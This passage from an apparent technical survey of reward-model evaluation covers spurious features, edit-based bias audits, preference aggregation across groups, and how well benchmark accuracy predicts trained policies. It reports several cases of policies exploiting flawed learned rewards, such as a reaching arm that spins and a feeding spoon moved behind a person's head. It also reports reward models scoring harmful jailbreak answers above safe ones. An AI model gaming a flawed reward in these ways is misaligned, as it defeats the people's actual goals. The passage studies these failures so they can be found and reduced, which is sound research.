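A reward model can order test pairs correctly for the wrong reasons if a feature that people don't care about is correlated with one that they do. The gridworld reward that responded to missing goal blocks looked accurate for this reason. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a similar test in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs that end at the goal, still water coincides with success, so a reward model can learn to reward still water. The agent can then earn reward by stopping anywhere.

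The mistake can be severe and still cost little accuracy. Suppose the responses to a prompt differ in substance, $a$, and polish, $b$. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their correlation in the audit data is 0.95, and people care only about substance. Two normally distributed scores with a correlation of $\rho$ order a share

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

of random pairs the same way. A reward model that scores only polish therefore gets 90% of pairs right. One that scores $2b-a$, and so takes points off for substance, still has a correlation of 0.82 with substance and gets 81% right.

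In training, the initial slope of the reference reward is $\operatorname{Cov}(a,\,2b-a)$, computed over the policy's own responses. If substance and polish are as closely linked in those responses as in the audit data, the slope is $2(0.95)-1=0.9$, and substance improves even though the learned reward gives it a negative weight. But if they vary independently, the slope is −1 and substance gets worse. The 81% agreement on the audit data is the same in both cases. A policy may also start with the two features linked and later learn to produce polished responses with little substance.

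### Three robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each simulator's built-in reward served as the reference. They produced 324 runs of varying quality by taking a policy that did the task well and replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair of runs using the reference reward, which gave 52,326 preferences.

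On pairs of new runs, the reward models had an accuracy of 96.6% for reaching, 97.6% for feeding and 92.8% for scratching. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on each reference reward:

| Task | Policy trained on | Learned return | Reference return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reaching | Reference reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
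| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | Reference reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | Reference reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward is higher for the policy that does the task badly. Reinforcement learning therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the failure comes from the reward itself.

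For example, part of the feeding robot's reference reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth, $-|d|$, where $d$ is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In most of the training runs, the spoon approached from in front, where $-|d|$ and $-d$ are equal, and the reward model learned something close to $-d$. It correctly scored feeding the person above spilling food, but it scored moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head even higher.

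The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast movement went with slightly higher reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. That weight hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the arm spun so fast that the speed term outweighed everything else in the learned reward. Removing inputs that don't affect the reference reward, such as speed, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position does affect the reference reward and the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between the two.

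Adding comparisons had mixed effects. Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%. In the reaching task, the same increase raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the trained policy's reference return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The data were less varied than the number of comparisons suggests, since even the largest set came from only 324 runs.

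Label noise made the reward models worse in a way that did not show up in the test data. Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between learned reward models and the reference for the feeding task. On the training runs, a model trained on noisy labels was closer to the reference than one trained on clean labels (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the behaviour the policies produced during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).

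Two obvious remedies failed. Penalizing the policy for leaving the training data made its behaviour worse. Collecting new comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds kept test error low, but performance was still poor. The second result contrasts with the Atari experiments, where the policy persistently exploited the reward model only when that model was frozen, though Tien and colleagues describe their test as preliminary. They did not find the problem in a task where a simulated running robot earns reward almost entirely for forward speed. With the largest dataset, the reward model for that task correctly scored the better policy higher.

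### Changing one property at a time

Ordinary test pairs can't show which feature a reward model used if the features always change together. An auditor can separate the features by editing a response or prompt so that, ideally, only one feature changes.

An early version of this test swapped the question. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired similar prompts that need different answers, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and subtractive colour models. Given one prompt and both answers, their 7-billion-parameter reward models scored the correct answer higher only 53.6% of the time, while people chose it 82.8% of the time. Given one answer and both prompts, the models scored the answer higher with the right prompt 49.4% of the time. The 53.6% figure is more worrying for a policy, because the 49.4% figure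 comes from comparing scores across prompts, and training on pairs does not determine how those scores compare.

A flaw in the benchmark can let a reward model order pairs correctly for the wrong reasons. In the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, every right solution puts its answer in a typeset box and every wrong one under an "Answer" heading, so a program that only looked for the box would score 100%. When *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. In that worst case, the format decided at least a fifth of the pairs, although the reward model clearly used the mathematics too.

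Edited pairs need human judgements as well, because a preference for some property isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model make responses longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per property. Four reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time on average, but people usually did too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Disagreement across all five properties was 39.4%, though some of it must come from noise in a majority of three votes.

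The training data explain part of this. When only one response in a training pair used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have exaggerated this slight preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the edited response was rejected. This reduced disagreement with people by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For flattery, where the reward models had preferred the edited version less often than people did, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The audit prompt in *BiasReducer* (2026) restricts its judge to flagging agreement, confidence or length that the user's request doesn't warrant.

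### Rewriting the rewrite

A language model asked to change one property of a text usually changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrects typos whatever else it is told to do. If the original has typos and the edited version doesn't, the difference in their scores includes the effect of fixing the typos.

Their solution is to edit twice. To measure the effect of an attribute on a response $y$ that lacks it, they ask for a version $y'$ that has the attribute, then ask for $y'$ to be changed back, giving $y''$. The estimated effect is the average of

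$$M(x,y')-M(x,y'').$$

The rewriter produced both versions, so its usual side effects cancel. If a response already has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it, the second restores it, and the order of subtraction is reversed.

One of their tests measured how starting with a vowel affected a film review's score, which it should not affect at all. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, and with its typos corrected, it scored −5.6. Rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests a 2-point penalty for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct penalty of zero.

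The method is unbiased if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. Neither condition is certain to hold for an attribute like length, since a long response has more room for side effects. On several leading reward models of the time, the method gave much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. But their estimate is an average over prompts, so it could be near zero for a reward model that favours length on half the prompts and penalizes it on the rest.

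### Biases in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. Four are recent and score well on benchmarks, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The length test used school mathematics problems and paired a wrong solution with a right one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The hedging test compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The sycophancy test added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions where the reward model otherwise gave the right option the highest score.

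| Reward model | Accuracy, concise right solution | Accuracy, padded right solution | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
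| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |

The DeBERTa model does no better than chance when the solutions have similar lengths. On a test set where the right solutions happened to be longer, it would appear to be 84% accurate at mathematics.

The four newer models have the opposite bias, perhaps because their developers selected training data to remove the preference for length. The padded solutions may also be worse, since a small language model wrote them and Fein and colleagues, unlike Reber and colleagues, didn't correct for side effects. Still, AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores have a correlation of +0.37 with length across the responses in RewardBench 2, which on its own would suggest that the model prefers longer responses.

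When both answers were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher at most 10% of the time on any of the four question sets. A policy that can't work out an answer would therefore usually get a higher reward for stating a guess firmly than for hedging.

Fein and colleagues also report that rewards correlate with how typical a response is of particular language models, with an average absolute correlation of about 0.1. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text more typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This is weaker evidence of bias than the edits provide, because differences in quality or topic could explain the correlations. For this analysis, the researchers did not change the style of a response while keeping its content, and they pooled responses to different prompts.

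To remove a bias from a reward model, researchers averaged its internal activations over examples with the property and over examples without it. They then subtracted the activations' component along the difference between the two averages before the final layer computed the score. For hedging, this cut the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to about zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after, so the benchmark result did not reflect a large change in what the reward models favoured. The method worked less well for sycophancy, where it tended to reduce agreement with users who were right as well as those who were wrong.

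An earlier length correction, by Huang and colleagues, reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length in pooled data but not within prompts. On 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, the pooled figure fell from 0.32 to 0.04, while the within-prompt figure rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the within-prompt correlation changed from +0.09 to −0.23, so best-of-64 selection would have gone from slightly favouring long responses to clearly favouring short ones. Removing the activation component reduced the average within-prompt size to 0.04.

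### Would a policy ever write the edited responses?

Some edits produce text that looks nothing like a policy's output, such as one of the 28 in *reWordBench*, which puts ten quotation marks on each side of the text. More natural changes often lower accuracy less. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on chat pairs by 5.0 percentage points, while the other edits lowered it by 15.9. On safety pairs, however, paraphrasing lowered accuracy slightly more than the other edits did. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may not reflect natural variation, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that an effect on the score doesn't show how a trained policy will behave.

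The slope calculation makes the objection precise. Suppose the learned score is a weighted sum of features, $M=\sum_k w_k\phi_k$. At the start of training, the mean of feature $j$ changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_j,\phi_k\mid g)\Big].$$

Edits measure the weights, but the covariances depend on the policy's own responses. If the policy never writes rows of quotation marks, the weight on them has no effect at first.

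However, optimization changes which responses the policy writes. Few if any of the feeding robot's training runs put the spoon behind the patient's head, and if an auditor had edited a run to put it there, someone could have objected that the edit was unnatural. The trained policy put the spoon there because the reward was higher. Some evidence also suggests that resistance to artificial edits is useful in practice. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the damage from all edits on chat pairs. Language models aligned with it produced the better output in up to 59% of comparisons with models aligned with a standard reward model.

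The formula also implies that correcting one feature can change another. If confident answers tend to be shorter, a penalty on length pushes the policy towards confident answers, even if the penalty doesn't measure confidence. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues observed this pattern in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. As they increased the length penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), and the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but didn't change on multiple-choice questions.

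Confidence and accuracy stayed the same without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. It is less clear that the policy lost accuracy because it became more confident. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy on open questions but not on multiple-choice ones.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on audit data can determine whether such a correction will help, even if the auditor knows the reference reward of every response. They construct four starting policies with the same audit data, reward model and correction. After training, the correction improves the reference reward for two of the policies but not for the other two. Similarly, the value of $2b-a$ depended on the policy in the example of substance and polish. The proof assumes that the audit responses come from a different source than the policy's own responses, which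 is normal for benchmarks.

A review of 30 published corrections to reward models found that 12 reported better results from a trained or selected policy without measuring enough of the side effects. The review recommends using the corrected reward for best-of-n selection or a short training run, starting from at least two different policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses. A policy could still exploit a feature other than these three.

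## What does averaging over people hide?

A reward model usually learns from many people's judgements without any record of who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Who made the judgement and which criterion they applied can both be hidden context. The model still gives each response a single score, so training has to combine conflicting judgements.

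They prove that standard training combines them by a voting rule called the Borda count. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer option $a$ to option $b$, the Borda count of $a$ is the average of $p(a,b)$ over all $m$ options, with $p(a,a)=\tfrac12$. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices as well as possible, the predicted win rates of each option have the same total as its actual win rates:

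$$\sum_{b}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sum_b p(a,b) = m\,\mathrm{BC}(a).$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. This assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model is flexible enough to give any option any score. The Borda count depends on how often people prefer an option, but not on how strongly they prefer it.

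### A mild preference against a serious harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, but most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Suppose that the two possible responses have these utilities, meaning how good each one is for a user:

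| Response | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Mentions the grant | 5 | 10 | 6.0 |

If all users choose the response that is better for them, 80% of the choices are for the response that leaves out the grant. A reward model that scores this response 1.39 points higher predicts the same 80%. Its pairwise accuracy is also 80%, the highest that any single ordering could achieve. But its accuracy is 100% for high-income users and 0% for low-income users, and it gives the higher score to the response with the lower average utility.

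More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. If low-income users valued the response with the grant at 1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but the response without it would have the higher average utility (4.8 against 4.2). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method based only on comparisons can always rank options correctly by average utility. Standard training does so when the variation between people is independent and follows the same distribution for every option, so ordinary differences in taste may cause little error. In this example, the variation is linked across responses, because the users who lose most from one gain most from the other.

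Random variation in people's choices gives a little information about how much they care. If each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the utilities in the table, high-income users choose to leave out the grant 73% of the time and low-income users almost never do. The pooled share of choices to leave it out falls from 80% to 58%, so the learned reward still ranks the two options in the wrong order. With these utilities, mentioning the grant has the higher average utility once low-income users make up 9% of the population, but the learned reward ranks it higher only once they make up 32%.

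In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost. With utilities from 0 to 10, the same kind of random choice and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average. Standard training has a worse guarantee, especially when a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a policy that wins at least half the votes against any other allowed policy, and its guarantee is essentially the best possible. But it would also leave out the grant in this example, because the response without the grant wins most of the votes.

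### How a third option changes the order

The Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote when there are two options, but it may not when there are more. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven of its ten pairwise votes and blue wins six, so red gets the highest score even though three of the five people prefer blue to red. If green were not an option, blue would win by three votes to two.

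Green is nobody's favourite, but including it reverses the order of the other two. The learned order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the annotators saw. A developer might blame the reward model for the reversal even though the model has fitted the data correctly.

### Mixing two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the hidden context was the criterion people used to choose between responses. They used HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons between chatbot responses. In one half, people had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together.

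They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts on which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is pairwise accuracy on the ordinary helpfulness data.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
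| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both halves is only 4.4 points less accurate on helpfulness than the specialist, but it prefers the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks. In one half of the data, people usually preferred the more helpful answer, and a harmful answer to a jailbreak is often the more helpful one.

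The last two rows show the proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In the simpler of two versions, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predicted probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the other version, which gives a probability to each of a fixed set of scores. If people disagree about a response, its range should be wide, and a developer can rank responses by the low end of the range. Doing so roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard model, at a cost of two points of helpfulness accuracy. Predicting a distribution and then ranking by its average made the rate worse, so the improvement came from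 the caution.

The spread is also a useful warning. In the simpler version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variance in predicted scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture. A developer could notice this drop without knowing that the data mixed two criteria.

Ranking by the low end would favour mentioning the grant, since the worst outcome is then 5 instead of 0. But the reward model can't learn the spread from choices between those two responses, so it would need other comparisons. Ranking by the low end also gives a small group a near-veto over responses that most people like.

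### Agreement by country and group

Researchers often use PRISM to measure agreement by group. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses to prompts they had written. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested an older general-purpose reward model on participants from seven countries. The model's pairwise accuracy averaged 58.6%, ranging from 51.6% for Mexico to 64.1% for South Africa. Further training on each country's own preferences raised accuracy for Mexico to 60.9% but lowered it for South Africa to 61.8%.

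The participants judged different prompts, so the Mexican pairs may have been harder, and each test set contained only about 15% of a country's participants. The results therefore don't establish that the reward model is worse at predicting Mexican preferences in particular. The further training also adapted the model to PRISM conversations in general. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be annotator error. When they trained only on pairs that the original model had ranked differently from a country's participants, average accuracy fell to 46.9%, presumably because the model unlearned preferences that it shared with them.

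Surveys avoid the problem of different prompts by asking everyone the same questions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven older reward models to score the possible answers to US opinion-poll questions, converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups similarly (average rank correlation 0.67). The overall match is hard to interpret because doubling every score would change the probabilities without changing which answer the model prefers. A person may also want a chatbot to give a balanced answer instead of repeating their own opinion.

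Like the overall average, a group's average can hide disagreement among its members. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people across five countries and found wide disagreement about values within every country. Ordinary test data can miss this disagreement because the candidate responses are too similar. If a grieving user asks for comfort and every candidate is secular, a reward model can agree with both religious and secular people's choices, but the data don't show whether either group would prefer a religious answer. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a language model for four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

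Some differences in how people rate responses don't change which response they prefer. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a separate line from reward-model scores to ratings for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, because some people rate everything higher or use more of the scale. These corrections predicted the ratings better but left pairwise accuracy unchanged at 68.3%, since a line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order. Participants' demographics explained very little of the variation in these lines.

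A reward model can also treat groups differently when a prompt mentions a person's race or gender. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B tends to score the same response higher when the prompt describes a white or male person. On its own, this difference is a prompt offset that GRPO subtracts, but it could bias how data is filtered across prompts. The paper also finds that the reward model prefers responses tailored to the demographic group in the prompt, and GRPO does reinforce this tailoring.

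### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests agreement with individual users. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Human raters scored how well the responses met the criteria, giving the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. They rated both kinds highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the second scored somewhat lower (4.3 to 4.7, against 4.9 to 5.0).

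The best judge, also Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. But the judges had no information about the user in the main test, so their mistakes don't show that they would misjudge a user whose wishes they knew. When Ma and colleagues supplied the user's criteria, Gemini-3-Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time. Inferring the criteria from a user's past questions was harder. Adding those questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate, but using a separate model trained to turn them into likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

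Ma and colleagues also used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for reinforcement learning, and had another language model grade the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalized benchmarks. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so neither result is significant, although Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second in both selection and reinforcement learning.

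### Which disagreements are errors?

A policy that gives everyone the same response can't satisfy people who want different ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implicitly applies some rule for settling such conflicts. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, summarized in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), supports using average utility. If individuals and society both choose rationally under uncertainty, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. But applying this rule requires comparing how much different people care, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer could reasonably prefer a rule closer to majority voting for many questions,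 though probably not for the grant.

Pooling can also work well in practice. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to compare language models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences 4.3 points above the original model, and one personalized to each participant 5.8 points above it. Pooled training achieved about three-quarters of the gain from personalization, but the average difference of 1.5 points could hide a large benefit for a few people.

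The same study shows that a simulation can match people's average preferences closely while predicting individual preferences poorly. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the models. The simulated users' overall preferences correlated with the real participants' at 0.98 to 0.99. For individual rankings, the rank correlation was only 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.57 between participants' own rankings and their ratings of the same conversations.

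A reward model's accuracy for one group doesn't distinguish wrong predictions from choices in favour of another group. Suppose most low-income users and most high-income users have the same preference on 90 of 100 pairs and opposite preferences on the other 10. One model orders 70 of the 90 shared pairs correctly and matches low-income users on all 10 disputed pairs. Another orders 80 of the shared pairs correctly and matches high-income users on all 10 disputed pairs. Both models agree with low-income users on 80 pairs. The first model's 20 disagreements with them are all wrong predictions, which better training could fix. The second model's 20 disagreements are 10 wrong predictions and 10 choices in favour of high-income users, which the developer would have to defend on other grounds.

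A reward model that must be equally accurate for every group still has to choose between groups when they disagree. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) defines a fair reward model as one that is equally likely to order a pair correctly for every group. If the model is equally accurate for two groups on the pairs where they agree, this definition requires it to side with each group on half of the disputed pairs, regardless of the groups' sizes or how much each has at stake.

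Some conflicts disappear once the hidden context is added to the prompt. If the chatbot asks about family income before giving advice, the reward model can use the answer to score advice that mentions the grant higher for the students who need it. If it still gives a higher score to advice that omits the grant for a low-income student, its prediction is wrong.

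## Do better benchmark scores lead to better trained policies?

Most benchmarks report pairwise accuracy, which can't be inflated by differences between prompts. But it doesn't show which pairs the reward model gets wrong, how large its mistakes are, or whether a policy would ever produce those responses. Ma and colleagues call the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap". Several groups have measured this gap by optimizing policies against many reward models and comparing the results.

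### Selection is easier to predict than training

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, created a setting in which the reference reward is known exactly. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the reference and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized the imperfect reward and measured how much the reference reward rose, as a share of the rise from optimizing the reference itself.

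The rank correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

Accuracy would be a complete guide if the reward model's errors were pure noise. If the learned score equals the reference score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the arcsine formula given earlier implies that an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between the two scores. When selection raises the learned reward, on average about 65% of that gain (the square of the correlation) is also a gain in reference reward. Wen and colleagues found cases that departed from this relationship. With one reward model as the reference, the reference score hardly fell however hard they selected.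 With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all of the imperfect versions, including some with similar accuracy. So the errors were not pure noise, even though the researchers had flipped the labels at random.

For best-of-n selection, the most predictive test pairs had a preferred response from the middle of the reference ranking and a rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the preferred response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. PPO changes the policy more, so the policy soon writes mostly good responses, which the reward model has to tell apart. Taking the test responses from the policy's starting model made no consistent difference.

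The subject of the test pairs also mattered for best-of-n selection. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other subjects. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics pairs was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's behaviour on others.

Testing five responses per prompt instead of two made accuracy slightly more predictive, raising the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n selection and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt usually worked better than more prompts, although this advantage shrank as the test set grew. For a fixed number of noisy pairwise judgements, extra responses per prompt helped only up to a point for selection and made no significant difference for PPO.

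Malik and colleagues found a larger difference between selection and training with realistic reward models. Scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results averaged over seven tasks. The 113 reward models ranged from weak to very good, which makes a high correlation more likely.

They then trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable model trained directly on preferences averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models produced worse policies. Most reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies about as good as the comparison model, so a developer would have gained little by choosing the highest-scoring one.

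Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. These reward models had started from a different model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Even a small mismatch could cause this. The policy was a version of Tulu 3 and the mismatched reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, but both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

The same version of Tulu 3 wrote all the candidates in the best-of-n test, where reward models of many origins did well. It's therefore likely that the mismatched reward models could rank the policy's initial responses but misjudged responses it learned to write later, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

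The problem can also occur without mismatched models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat responses. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model gained reward by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

### Which statistic predicted human votes?

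These experiments used automatic checks or other models to judge the trained policies, but Frick and colleagues used human judges. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and used each of nine reward models to turn the responses into a set of preference pairs. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each set with direct preference optimization, and visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained copies.

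Pairwise accuracy on earlier human votes was the best predictor of how people rated the trained policies. A reward model's ability to rank whole AI systems had almost no relation to the ratings. Athene-RM-70B's accuracy of 66.6% was therefore more informative than its rank correlation of 0.93. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category.

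With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 is the highest of many correlations they calculated. The test was also unusually similar to how the reward models were used, because the test pairs, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena. The policies learned only from responses written by the original model, so they had less opportunity to exploit the reward models' mistakes than in PPO. Even so, four of the nine policies were rated slightly lower than the original model, though within the margin of error.

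### How far apart are the scores?

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the learned scores over the responses a policy generates for one prompt.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and two reward models score them:

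| Response | Reference reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Model 1 orders all three pairs correctly, and Model 2 gets B and C the wrong way round. The within-prompt covariance gives the initial slope of the reference reward. For a policy that writes A and B equally often and almost never C, the slope is 0.0025 with Model 1 and 0.5 with Model 2, so the less accurate model improves this policy 200 times as fast at first. For a policy that writes B and C equally often and almost never A, the slope is 0.25 with Model 1 and −0.25 with Model 2, so Model 1 is clearly better.

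Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training no matter how accurate the reward model is. If $v$ is the average reward variance at the start, the time needed to raise the reference reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum training time ten times as long. In a simplified setting where training adjusts each response's probability separately, they show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that orders almost every pair wrongly.

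In one set of experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward could give a better policy than training on the reference reward itself, if the learned reward had higher variance.

Comparing the variance of reward models' scores makes sense only if the scores are on a common scale, since multiplying every score by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold without adding any information. High variance also speeds up learning in the wrong direction, so variance is useful alongside accuracy but can't replace it.

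### Two judges with the same accuracy

Some reward models write an explanation before choosing between two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, one trained for judging (RRM-32B) and one general-purpose language model (Qwen3-14B). The two models were almost equally accurate on three sets of test pairs, one of which consists of human votes that Frick and colleagues collected.

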